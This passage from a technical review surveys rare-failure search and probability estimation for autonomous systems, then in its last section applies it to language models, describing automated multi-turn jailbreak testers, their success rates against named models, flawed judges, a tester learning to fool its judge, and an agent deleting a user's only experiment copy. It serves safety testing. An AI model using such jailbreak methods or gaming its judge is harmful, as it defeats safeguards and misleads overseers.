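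The assumption seems to have held in both tasks, since the estimates agreed with reference values from 5 million and 20 million random runs. This check is possible only when failures are common enough to measure without the method. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random testing alongside the method and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but if random testing finds no failures, the estimate still depends entirely on the predictor.

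In the more recent *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well failures carry over between agents. They trained a failure predictor on one agent, used it to choose tests for another, and retrained it after every 5,000 tests. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the predictor ranks failing tests above safe ones.

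| Task | Trained on another agent | The same predictor after 150,000 tests | Trained on the tested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey as a team | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Navigating as a team | 0.119 | 0.592 | 0.668 |
| Two-legged walking | 0.182 | 0.267 | 0.214 |

In the navigation task, the other agent was just a different version of the tested one, yet its failures didn't predict the tested agent's failures well. In the walking task, the other agent used a different algorithm, but the predictor's performance dropped much less. Testers therefore can't assume that similar agents have similar failures.

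Yang and colleagues chose 20 per cent of the tests at random, regardless of the predictor's output. Without these random tests, the retrained predictor for the walking task recognised only 4 per cent of failures, compared with 27 per cent when they were included. It had been retrained on tests selected using its own output, so it continued to miss the failures it had missed at first.

For testers who can run a limited number of tests, Yang and colleagues also combined three ready-made predictors and adjusted only their weights. After 10,000 tests, the combination scored 0.541 in the navigation task, against 0.213 for retraining. But one of the three predictors had learned from the tested agent, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can pick out a good predictor if it has one. Yang and colleagues measured how well their tests find failures but did not estimate the probability of failure.

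### Learned sampling policies

When no weaker version is available, a solver can learn a sampling policy $q(x \mid s)$ while it tests. In their 2022 work on rare events, Corso and colleagues gave two algorithms for this. The first, policy gradient adaptive importance sampling (PG-AIS), starts with a policy close to $p$ and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs, 200 in their experiments, and score how close each came to failure.
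2. Set a bar that a fixed share of the runs passes, and treat those runs as failures for now. The bar never goes beyond the real failure threshold.
3. Raise the probability of the disturbances in the runs that passed, in proportion to each run's importance weight.

The update resembles an ordinary policy gradient, but the importance weight replaces the return. AST's reward makes a solver increasingly favour the most likely failure. In PG-AIS, a failure that the policy produces too often gets a smaller weight and so affects the update less. The policy therefore tends towards producing failures in their natural proportions.

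The second algorithm, value-based adaptive importance sampling (VB-AIS), learns $Q(s, x)$, the probability of failure after disturbance $x$ in state $s$. It then makes $q(x \mid s)$ proportional to $p(x \mid s)\,Q(s, x)$. This is the ideal rule with a learned $Q$ in place of $V(s'_x)$, so the solver doesn't have to simulate each disturbance to find the next state.

Corso and colleagues tested both on a controller that balances a pendulum upright. The solver pushed the pendulum at each of 20 steps, choosing from five fixed pushes or from a continuous range. Random pushes make the controller fail about twice in 100,000 runs. Each method had 50,000 runs, and the table shows its average error over ten trials as a percentage of the true probability. The cross-entropy method also learns a sampling distribution, but one that does not depend on the state.

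| Method | Fixed pushes | Continuous pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, best version | 51% | 25% |
| PG-AIS, one policy | 22% | 51% |
| PG-AIS, best version | 11% | 10% |
| VB-AIS, best version | 35% | 30% |

The single policy with continuous pushes made the same kind of error as the drone sampler with the false zero. It tended to learn only one of the two directions the pendulum can fall, so its estimates were about half the true value. The estimates varied by only about two percentage points between trials, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the mistake. Two or four policies can specialise in different failures if they are trained together and each run is assigned to the policy most likely to have produced it.

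The lowest errors are about as small as this test can measure, because the reference value for continuous pushes is itself uncertain by roughly 10 per cent. It came from 5 million random runs, which contain about 98 failures. In early trials, neither algorithm worked when each disturbance had many components.

Delecki and colleagues extended the idea to longer runs and larger disturbances in December 2024. Their algorithm, SPAIS, keeps a collection of runs that increasingly resembles a sample of failures. In each round, the current policy proposes a new run to replace each stored one. SPAIS accepts the new run with probability $\min(1, w'/w)$, where $w'$ and $w$ measure how likely the new and old runs should be in the sample, relative to how likely the policy is to produce them. SPAIS then trains the policy to imitate the stored runs.

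They compared it with three other methods, again with 50,000 runs and ten trials each. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true probability.

| System | Decisions | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
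| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

SPAIS had the lowest error on every system, and the longest runs did not have the highest error. Importance weights can therefore stay manageable over 200 decisions if the policy responds to the state. PG-AIS did worse than random sampling on three of the four systems, and on both aircraft systems its estimates averaged about a tenth of the true probability. The comparison may be unfair to PG-AIS, the older method, because its error on the pendulum is close to the 51 per cent that Corso and colleagues reported for a single policy, and they reported only 10 per cent with two policies.

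The four test systems fail in about 2 to 7 of every 100,000 runs, so even random sampling found one to three failures per trial on average. The results also don't show how well the method would work if failures were much rarer, such as one in a billion runs.

Both algorithms for continuous pushes rely on a graded score. PG-AIS needs one to set its bar. SPAIS replaces the yes-or-no result with a smooth curve, because otherwise almost every proposed run would count for nothing. If $g$ is a run's shortfall from failure, a run well short of failure belongs in the sample with a strength whose logarithm is about

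$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{g}{0.01}.$$

This has the same form as the AST reward with a distance heuristic, with a penalty of 100 points per unit of distance. The score does less harm here because the final estimate counts only real failures and corrects each with its weight. But a misleading score can still keep the policy from reaching some failures.

### Sampling around an AST policy

In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) of NASA's Ames Research Center tried to reuse a solver that AST had already trained. They note that such a solver can't serve as a sampler on its own. In the drone example, a solver that had learned the most likely failure would always choose two gusts in a row, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of failure as 0.01 every time instead of 0.028.

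They therefore spread the samples around the policy's choices. At each step, their sampler draws from the ordinary model with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise from a copy of that model shifted so that its average is the disturbance the AST policy would choose.

The method was tested on a simple runway example for which a formula gives the true failure probability, $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training samples and ten million further samples, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. Random sampling would need about $2 \times 10^{13}$ runs to reach the same precision.

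The ordinary draws keep every failure possible, but mixing them in at each step does little to limit the weights in long trajectories. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 50 decisions, a failure that needs ordinary draws throughout could be sampled as little as $9 \times 10^{-16}$ times as often as under $p$, and would then receive an enormous weight. If the sampler instead decided once per run whether to use the ordinary model, no weight could exceed 2. Lipkis and Agogino mention later work that avoids unstable weights by using the AST policy as the starting point for a random walk through failures.

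They also trained an AST policy against ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small drones, and the policy caused a failure in 97 per cent of runs. They do not report a failure probability for that system. They reward the AST solver for every reduction in the distance to failure, which is a form of potential-based shaping, so this approach also begins with a heuristic.

### Multilevel splitting

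Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, approaches failure in stages without learning a policy. It needs a cost $c(\mathbf{x})$ that falls as a run gets closer to failure, and a series of thresholds $h_1 > h_2 > \dots > h_K$, the last of which marks failure. The probability of failure is then a product of much larger probabilities:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(c < h_1) \times P(c < h_2 \mid c < h_1) \times \dots \times P(c < h_K \mid c < h_{K-1}).$$

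The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a version that sets the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ runs from $p$ and sort them by cost.
2. Keep a fixed share, such as the tenth with the lowest costs. The highest cost among them becomes the next threshold, and the share is the estimate of that stage's probability.
3. Copy the surviving runs until there are $N$ again, then vary each copy through a series of small random changes to its disturbances.
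4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, and multiply the shares.

For a failure probability of one in a million, keeping a tenth of the runs at each stage takes six stages. With 1,000 runs per stage and ten random changes to each copy, the total is about 51,000 simulations. If the runs in each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 23 per cent, and random sampling would need around 19 million runs to match it. Copies of the same run are not fully independent, so the real error is larger. The survey reports that splitting works better in many dimensions than methods that fit an explicit distribution, because splitting needs no formula for the distribution of failures.

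A failure flag has the same value for every safe run, so methods that rely on intermediate thresholds have none to use and reduce to random sampling. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their predictor with such methods.

A graded cost makes the method work but may reintroduce the heuristic with all its defects. If the cost were the final distance at the crosswalk, the first selection would keep the runs in which the car stopped and discard the near misses at speed. Random changes would eventually produce such near misses again, so the estimate would still be correct given unlimited runs. With only a few thousand, however, runs with stopped cars could fill the population, and the estimate would be far too low.

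### What an empty search shows

According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, testers declare a system safe either when they have adequately explored the possible disturbances without finding a failure, or when they have estimated the probability of failure and found it acceptably low. What counts as adequate exploration depends on how the testers chose the runs.

If testers draw $N$ runs at random from $p$ and see no failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $3/N$. The chance that all $N$ runs pass is about $e^{-N P_{\text{fail}}}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $N P_{\text{fail}} = 3$.

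Random testing of mature systems takes a great many runs. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker that would accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. It would need to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be confident of meeting that standard. After $2/P_{\text{fail}}$ runs, the chance of having seen no failure is still 14 per cent (Uesato and colleagues put it above 50 per cent, which doesn't follow from their formula). When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. The learned estimator selected a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose.

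The $3/N$ limit doesn't apply to a solver that chooses its own disturbances. In the earlier example, a collision requires the pedestrian to slow down at five particular steps, which happens under the ordinary model with probability $0.09^5$, or about 6 times in a million runs. If training has reduced the solver's probability of choosing this disturbance to 5 per cent at each step, it has a 73 per cent chance of completing a million runs without a collision. From those runs, the formula would put the failure probability below 3 in a million, when the true value is about twice that limit.

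A search that finds no failure is evidence against one only to the extent that the solver would have found a failure if it existed. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a system does or doesn't have a serious defect. An empty search lowers the probability of a defect from 50 to 9 per cent if the solver finds such defects 90 per cent of the time, but only to 44 per cent if it finds them 20 per cent of the time. Engineers can plant defects to measure the solver's detection rate, but the rate may be quite different for defects nobody has thought of. In the hard version of the crosswalk, two of the three solvers found no collisions although collisions were possible.

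Importance sampling doesn't remove this difficulty. If no run fails, the estimate and its measured spread are both zero, which looks like perfect precision. To put an upper limit on the failure probability, testers need a known sampling distribution that covers every failure, and a limit on the weights. Drawing a fixed share of complete runs at random provides both. If 20 per cent of a million runs are random and all million pass, the 200,000 random runs show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1.5 in 100,000. The other 800,000 may be much more likely to expose a defect, but they can't lower that limit unless the testers know how much more likely.

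For a black box, then, testers can put an upper limit on the probability of failure only if they have an estimate with a known error. The limit holds only for the simulator and disturbance model used to calculate it. If real pedestrians turn back ten times as often as the model assumes, the true risk may be well above the limit, however many runs the testers complete.

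## Reducing the number of decisions

The methods described so far mostly use as many decisions as the simulator requires. Engineers can instead give the solver fewer choices without shortening the run. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If the solver makes only five choices and the simulator repeats each one for 20 steps, there are 10⁵, few enough to try them all.

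As the combination locks showed, the difficulty of a search doesn't depend only on the number of possible sequences. Reducing the number of decisions leaves fewer sequences to search, but this helps only if failures are more common among those that remain, and there may be no failures among them.

### Holding each disturbance for longer

At the crosswalk, holding each disturbance for longer can make failures much more common, because random accelerations then cancel each other less. If the solver draws a new acceleration every second (20 steps) instead of every 0.05 seconds, the share of five-second runs in which the pedestrian gains at least 2 m/s in a given direction rises from 0.003 per cent to about 19 per cent.

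The likelihood term must still include all 100 steps. This does little harm under the Gaussian model, where steady acceleration is the most probable way to gain speed. Under the model in the three-step example, however, slowing down 20 times in a row has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. If one slow step is enough to cause the collision, a solver that holds every disturbance for 20 steps can find only a far less likely version of it. Engineers can then use that failure as a demonstration and refine it with shorter steps, as Koren and colleagues did when they shortened the time between decisions from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds.

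Las Vegas tree search starts with long segments and adds shorter ones as it goes. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, developed it for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as gear changes. The solver builds each run from segments with constant inputs:

1. It picks a level of detail. Level 0 has the longest segments and only extreme values, with every input at its minimum or maximum. Higher levels add values in between and can use shorter segments. At first, each level is half as likely as the one before.
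2. It picks a segment from that level in one of four ways, all equally likely. It can take an untried segment, a random tried one, the tried one with the lowest robustness (the smallest margin to a violation), or the one whose best known continuation had the lowest robustness.
3. It appends the segment and repeats the process until the run fails or can no longer fail, then starts a new run.

As the solver rules out coarse segments, the finer levels become more likely. The main test system, an automatic transmission with throttle and brake inputs, used six levels. The four segments of level 0 share 51 per cent of the initial probability, while the 96 segments of the finest level share 1.6 per cent.

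Ernst and colleagues compared the method with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimiser guided by robustness. For each requirement, each method had 50 trials of up to 300 runs. The table covers four of the seven requirements and gives the number of successful trials, followed by the average number of runs in those trials.

| Requirement to violate | Random sampling | CMA-ES | Las Vegas tree search |
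|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 43 (107 runs) | 50 (40 runs) | 50 (8.5 runs) |
| Speed is above 30 in third gear | 50 (41 runs) | 50 (13 runs) | 50 (33 runs) |
| Speed is above 40 in fourth gear | 49 (67 runs) | 6 (18 runs) | 50 (23 runs) |
| Fuel mixture settles after a throttle change | 15 (129 runs) | 41 (121 runs) | 50 (3.9 runs) |

The fourth-gear result matters most for a search without heuristics. Robustness is infinite until the car reaches fourth gear, so it cannot guide the optimiser until then, and CMA-ES did far worse than random sampling. Tree search succeeded every time and needed about a third as many runs as random sampling.

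However, these tests don't measure the benefit of making fewer decisions, because the other methods also made few decisions per run. In the transmission tests they divided each run into four segments, and tree search divided it into two to four. Tree search had its largest advantage in the fuel test, but all three methods used ten segments there, so the advantage came from trying extreme values first. Failures were also more common than they are in a mature system. Random sampling found a failure in 61 per cent of all trials, and Ernst and colleagues think their method works because many inputs cause a failure.

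The leading tools now have similar success rates on standard tests of this kind. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports nearly the same rate for its own tool as for those in the field's 2024 competition. FalCAuN, an entrant in the 2025 competition, also uses coarse time steps. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, it divides inputs and outputs into discrete times and values, learns a finite model of the system from them, and searches that model for violations.

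### Leaving uncritical steps out of training

Dense reinforcement learning keeps every step of the simulation but trains on very few of them. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used it to train the traffic around a self-driving car. They call a state uncritical if every action there leads to the same expected result, so that $q(s,a) = v(s)$ for every action $a$. The average contribution of such a state to the policy gradient is

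$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, v(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In a finite batch the contributions don't cancel exactly, so they add noise. Removing them leaves the average gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. Feng and colleagues also prove that the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps removed, if critical and uncritical steps are equally noisy. They defend that assumption only for the early stage of training.

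The edited decision process links each critical state directly to the next. Training then propagates the result of a run back through far fewer states and excludes runs that have no critical states.

The exact values are unknown at the start, so Feng and colleagues instead use a driving model to make a cautious estimate of the probability of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. Their method keeps the states where this estimate indicates danger.

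Their first experiment isolates the effect of the editing well. On a three-lane highway, the solver controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car, choosing one of 33 actions for each every 0.1 seconds, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with no heuristic term. Ordinary PPO made no progress. The dense version used the same algorithm and reward but dropped 99.3 per cent of the steps and 80.5 per cent of the runs, and it learned to cause more crashes. Because the reward had no likelihood term, these crashes may be improbable. In one, three vehicles surrounded the car.

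The second experiment estimated the probability of a crash. At each critical step, the network set only the probability that one vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre. The crash estimate determined which vehicle and which manoeuvre. Otherwise, traffic behaved as in recorded driving. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent.

| Length of each test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
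|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 4 km, three lanes | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |

The 25 km result shows how the editing limits the variance of importance weights. At 100 km/h, the trip takes 9,000 steps. The method skipped 99.76 per cent of steps, which would leave about 22. The solver changes the traffic's behaviour only at those steps, so the weight is a product of about 22 factors instead of 9,000. If each factor had a second moment of 1.1, the second moment of the product would be about 8 instead of more than 10³⁷⁰.

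Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each. These ratios are not directly comparable with those in the table because the track tests used simpler traffic models.

The reductions are relative to random sampling, not to other importance sampling methods, and the test counts exclude the simulation used for training. But one round of training can speed up tests of several systems, since the same trained traffic also made tests of a second car model about a thousand times faster. When the solver learned from runs of its own changing policy, it underestimated the crash rate, so Feng and colleagues collected data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

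The approach is still in use. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites a 2025 article, co-authored by Feng, on using dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments.

### Splitting a traffic scene into pairs

The number of options at each step is also a problem when several vehicles can act at once. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) divided a traffic scene into pairs, each with the tested car and one other vehicle. They described a vehicle by 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal, which gives 900 states per vehicle and 810,000 per pair, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five vehicles together.

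For each pair, dynamic programming starts from the collisions and works backwards to compute the probability of failure in every state. The solver therefore doesn't have to find a first failure by chance, but it needs access to states that the basic AST interface does not expose. A neural network then estimates the probability of failure for the whole scene as a state-dependent weighted average of the pair values and a value it learns from scratch. The solver draws disturbances by the ideal sampling rule, with these estimates in place of the exact probabilities.

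The tested car had to turn left at a junction while other vehicles braked, sped up, or changed their turn signals or intentions. Four other vehicles with seven options each have 2,401 combinations per step. Corso and colleagues cut the number of combinations to 28 by letting only one vehicle act at a time. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles | Five vehicles |
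|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% (with the network) |

Sampling disturbances uniformly also found many collisions, but they were much less likely to occur. With five vehicles, their average log-likelihood was −7.4, compared with −0.9 for the new method.

If the value estimates were exact, every run would reach a failure wherever one was reachable, so the rates of 17 and 22 per cent mean that the estimates were still rough, that many starting positions allowed no failure, or both. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained only on the full scene, so it doesn't show how much the split into pairs contributed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have developed this combination of methods further.

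### Choosing a whole path at once

A solver can also choose a vehicle's entire path before the run starts. In *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024), the path is a smooth ten-second curve defined by five control points with three adjustable numbers each. The solver sets these 15 numbers instead of controlling the vehicle separately at each of 100 time steps. After each simulation, it adjusts the curve and runs the simulation again, up to 200 times per attempt. The long horizon therefore partly remains, as a series of adjustments across runs, and one attempt can take 20,000 simulator steps.

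GOOSE uses goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the solver receives a description of the result it should produce. Ransiek and colleagues write GOOSE's goals by hand, and these describe the finished scenario, whereas some other methods of this kind learn a series of intermediate targets. For a vehicle braking in front of the tested car, the goal is a distance of 0 m between the two, with an acceleration of at most 8 m/s² and a steering angle of at most 0.7 radians. For a vehicle cutting in, the goal also limits the angle of impact so that the vehicle can't simply ram the car.

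The reward is −1 after each simulation until the scenario meets every constraint, and then 0. (The printed formula would also give 0 when the scenario meets only one of the two kinds of constraint, which contradicts the explanation.) Because this reward is sparse, the solver uses hindsight experience replay, which treats an unsuccessful attempt as a success at a different goal. If the vehicles end up 12 m apart, the solver also stores that run as a success for the goal of 12 m. It can then learn how adjustments change the distance before it has caused a collision. But this works because the designer made distance part of the goal, so the method still uses the crosswalk heuristic in another form.

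Ransiek and colleagues tested GOOSE in three scenarios, in which a vehicle brakes, cuts in, or leaves the lane to reveal another vehicle. GOOSE learned faster and more consistently than DroQ, the standard algorithm it builds on, and soft actor-critic failed in all three. They plot the success rates but don't give the numbers. They also didn't test a version in which the solver steers the vehicle step by step, so we can't tell how much the smooth path helped.

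*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) goes further and removes all of the solver's decisions during the run. The solver generates only the starting scene, and reinforcement learning improves it using a score for how dangerous the resulting run was.

### Failures that shortening hides

Two hypothetical failures show what these methods can miss. In the first, the car's tracking filter becomes unstable if the measurement error switches between left and right at every step. In the second, a van pulls up beside the car early in the run. This looks harmless, but several seconds later the van blocks the car's only way to avoid a collision.

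| Method | Rapid switching | Early van |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas tree search | Hidden if faster than the shortest segment | Can find it if the van's move can fill a segment |
| Dense reinforcement learning | Can learn it only in states rated critical | Leaves it out of training if no crash seems near |
| Scene decomposition | Hidden if it acts through the filter's memory | Can find it within a pair, may miss it with a third vehicle |
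| GOOSE | Hidden, because the path is smooth | Can find it if the van is the controlled vehicle |
| Search over starting scenes | Hidden unless it arises without the solver | Can find it only if the start leads to it |

In the transmission tests, the shortest segment lasted 7.5 seconds, so tree search could not switch inputs faster than that, however many runs it had. Adding shorter segments at the finer levels would solve only part of the problem, because full throttle without braking exists only at level 0, where segments are longest. The finest level includes full throttle with 1/32 of full braking, but each segment there initially has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being chosen.

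Dense reinforcement learning, by contrast, can switch every 0.1 seconds, but the early van may fall outside its training data. Suppose the van's arrival raises the probability of a crash later in the run from 1 to 5 per cent but leaves the probability of a crash within the next second at zero. The step is then critical under the exact definition but not under the one-second estimate. The proof that the gradient is unbiased assumes the method keeps all critical states, so it doesn't cover this case.

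Feng and colleagues report a crash with a long lead-up. One vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and after 28 uncritical steps another vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. Presumably, the solver could learn this sequence because the cut-in was itself dangerous enough to count as critical. When the solver estimates the crash rate, the van can still arrive by chance, since traffic behaves normally during the skipped steps. The estimate can therefore remain unbiased, but training doesn't make such crashes more frequent.

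Scene decomposition handled a harmless-looking step well. In one collision, an approaching vehicle switched on its turn signal but drove straight on, and the tested car turned into its path. Dynamic programming works backwards from the collision, so it gives such a signal a high value. If a crash requires both that vehicle and another, however, the tested car may appear safe when paired with either one alone. Only the value learned from scratch can then reveal the danger, and learning it requires full runs that contain such crashes.

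GOOSE can change the early part of a path as easily as the end, but only for one vehicle. Its curve also cannot weave rapidly. With positive weights, a curve with five control points crosses any straight line at most four times, while a disturbance that alternates at each of 100 steps changes sides 99 times.

### Shortening as a heuristic

Each of these rules depends on a guess about where failures occur. Las Vegas tree search assumes that simple, extreme inputs often cause failures. Dense reinforcement learning assumes that an estimate of immediate danger identifies the steps that matter, and scene decomposition assumes that most danger involves one other vehicle. Feng and colleagues derived their reward without heuristics, as they say, but they still use the criticality estimate to choose the training data, the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

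A rule that removes sequences from the search can do more harm than a misleading reward, which still leaves every failure possible to find. If the rule excludes every sequence that leads to a particular failure, the search can't find that failure even with more computing.

The rules also differ in how much information they require. Held disturbances require only a segment length and the three functions of the AST interface. Tree search could run on a failure flag alone if it made its two robustness-based choices at random, though nobody appears to have measured how well that works. The other methods need positions and speeds, and dense reinforcement learning also needs a model of driving to estimate danger.

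Testers can reduce the risk by letting the solver change the disturbance at every step in some runs. Without such runs, a search that finds no failure provides no evidence about the sequences the rule removed.

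## Failure search in conversations and tool-using language models

The same kind of search can test language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The system under test may be a chatbot or an agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. The solver tries to make the model do something harmful by sending it messages or controlling what the tools return.

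### How the terms carry over

| | Crosswalk | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Pedestrian's acceleration and sensor errors | A message | A message, or the text a tool returns |
| State | Positions, speeds and the filter's memory | The conversation so far | The conversation, plus files, accounts and web pages |
| Horizon | 50 or 100 decisions | Number of turns | Number of messages or tool calls |
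| Failure check | Collision flag | A judge's rating of the reply | A judge, or a check of the environment, such as whether a file still exists |

A judge is usually another language model, which reads the conversation and rates it.

A message can be almost any text, whereas a disturbance at the crosswalk is only six numbers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the small language model GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Nearly all are gibberish, so a tester that drew tokens at random would almost never produce a meaningful message. Trained testers instead start from a language model that already writes fluent messages. A probability model of what users write is also much harder to build than one for sensor noise.

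### Random replies

Language models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same messages can produce different replies. In the crosswalk example, the list of past disturbances identified the state because the solver controlled all the randomness, but it doesn't control a language model's sampling. Suppose repeating a message produces a reply close enough to the original 80 per cent of the time. Replaying ten messages would then return the conversation to the stored situation in 11 per cent of attempts, and replaying 30 messages would do so in 0.1 per cent.

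Testers can avoid this by storing the replies as well as the messages. If they can supply any text as the conversation history, they can load the stored transcript and continue from there. With an agent, they also have to restore every file and account it has changed, which is possible in a closed test environment but not on outside websites.

Randomness also gives each sequence of messages its own probability of causing a failure, like the start conditions in Uesato and colleagues' tests. If a sequence causes a failure 5 per cent of the time, a tester has to try it 59 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

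### Judges that make mistakes

In the crosswalk example, the simulator protected against false alarms by confirming every collision. A judge does not provide that protection. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges are wrong by comparing them with human annotators on recorded agent runs.

Of the 600 software-engineering runs in the benchmark, 306 contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 per cent of these, but only 61 per cent of all the runs it flagged contained a mistake, so it also flagged about 161 of the 294 correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer correct runs, about 50, but found only 32 per cent of the faulty ones.

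These error rates would be too high for a search for rare failures. If an agent failed in one run out of 100, fewer than 2 per cent of either judge's flags would be real. Judges of conversations could do better, since recognising a harmful reply may be easier than spotting a coding mistake, but at any given error rate, a smaller share of flags is real as failures become rarer. A judge that wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000 can't by itself show that a system fails less than once in a million runs.

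Training a solver makes the problem worse, because the solver learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. If misleading the judge is easier than causing a real failure, training will favour it.

Checking the environment directly is more reliable, but the check covers only what its designer thought to include. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their recorded runs, including some in runs that passed the task's own test. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment. A keyword search missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions.

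### Testing with one message at a time

Early trained testers sent a single message per run, so they had no long conversation to plan. Their main difficulty was repetition, since a tester that finds one successful message tends to produce more like it. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by adding a novelty bonus for messages that differ from earlier ones. The bonus makes the failures more varied, but it doesn't help a tester find a failure that takes several turns to set up.

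### Choosing a strategy for each message

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, train a tester for whole conversations. They first published the method in August 2025 and later revised the paper to include newer models. Their tester makes decisions at two levels:

- A high-level policy reads the conversation and the goal, then chooses a strategy for the next message. One version picks from ten templates, and another writes a short instruction of its own.
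- A low-level policy reads the conversation and the strategy and writes the message, token by token.

Choosing a strategy for each message instead of choosing every token also reduces the number of decisions. A conversation of 30 messages with 50 tokens each requires 1,500 token choices but only 30 strategy choices. With ten strategy templates and five turns, there are just 100,000 possible sequences.

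The reward for each turn is

$$r_t = R(\text{reply}_t) - R(\text{message}_t),$$

where $R$ is the probability of "unsafe" according to LlamaGuard, a model that classifies harmful text. A reply rated 0.7 to a message rated 0.1 earns 0.6. The subtraction stops the tester from earning a reward just by writing something harmful that the target repeats. It also discourages messages that a safety filter would notice, but it isn't a likelihood term, because a very strange message costs nothing if it looks harmless. The method therefore searches for any failure, not a likely one.

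To train the low-level policy, Belaire and colleagues need to work out which tokens contributed to the reward. They select the five tokens in the message that received the most attention inside LlamaGuard, then blank them out one at a time and in pairs, which gives 15 altered messages. A token's credit is the average drop in reward across the altered messages that lack it. They include pairs because two words may have the same meaning, so that removing only one changes the reward little. The low-level reward also includes a term for similarity between the message and the strategy, to keep the policy from ignoring the strategy.

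LlamaGuard rates the target's original reply again alongside each altered message, and the target never answers the altered messages. The credit therefore measures a token's effect on the judge, not on the target. Not generating new replies saves a great deal of computing, but a word that persuaded the target to answer could get little credit if it doesn't change LlamaGuard's rating.

Belaire and colleagues trained the tester against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then used it on other models. They compared it with seven existing testers on held-out requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each tester got a harmful reply within the limit. The target always saw the full conversation.

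| Tester | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 turns | GPT-5.4-mini, 5 turns | Llama 3.1 8B, 30 turns | GPT-4o, 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level, own instructions | 62.5 | 41.0 | 95.0 | 55.0 |
| Two-level, templates | – | – | 96.0 | 43.5 |
| X-Teaming | 41.0 | 2.0 | 86.1 | 17.5 |
| MTSA | 28.4 | 8.0 | 77.0 | 31.5 |
| Ferret | 23.8 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 18.7 |
| PAIR | 22.6 | 0.0 | 52.5 | 12.5 |
| HARM | 17.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 6.3 |
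| APRT | 14.2 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 35.3 |
| WildTeaming | 10.3 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 15.0 |

Training the strategist and training the writer each raised the success rate. In a five-turn test on the Llama model, the full method succeeded on 75.2 per cent of requests. Training only the strategist gave 40.7 per cent, training only the writer gave 47.0 per cent, and training neither gave 2.1 per cent.

The two-level tester also seems to use the conversation history. Its success rate rose from 35 to 41 per cent when GPT-5.4-mini saw the full history instead of only the latest message, while no other tester's rate rose. Some of the other testers weren't designed for conversations, so Belaire and colleagues pasted all earlier turns into a single prompt for them, which may explain part of the gap.

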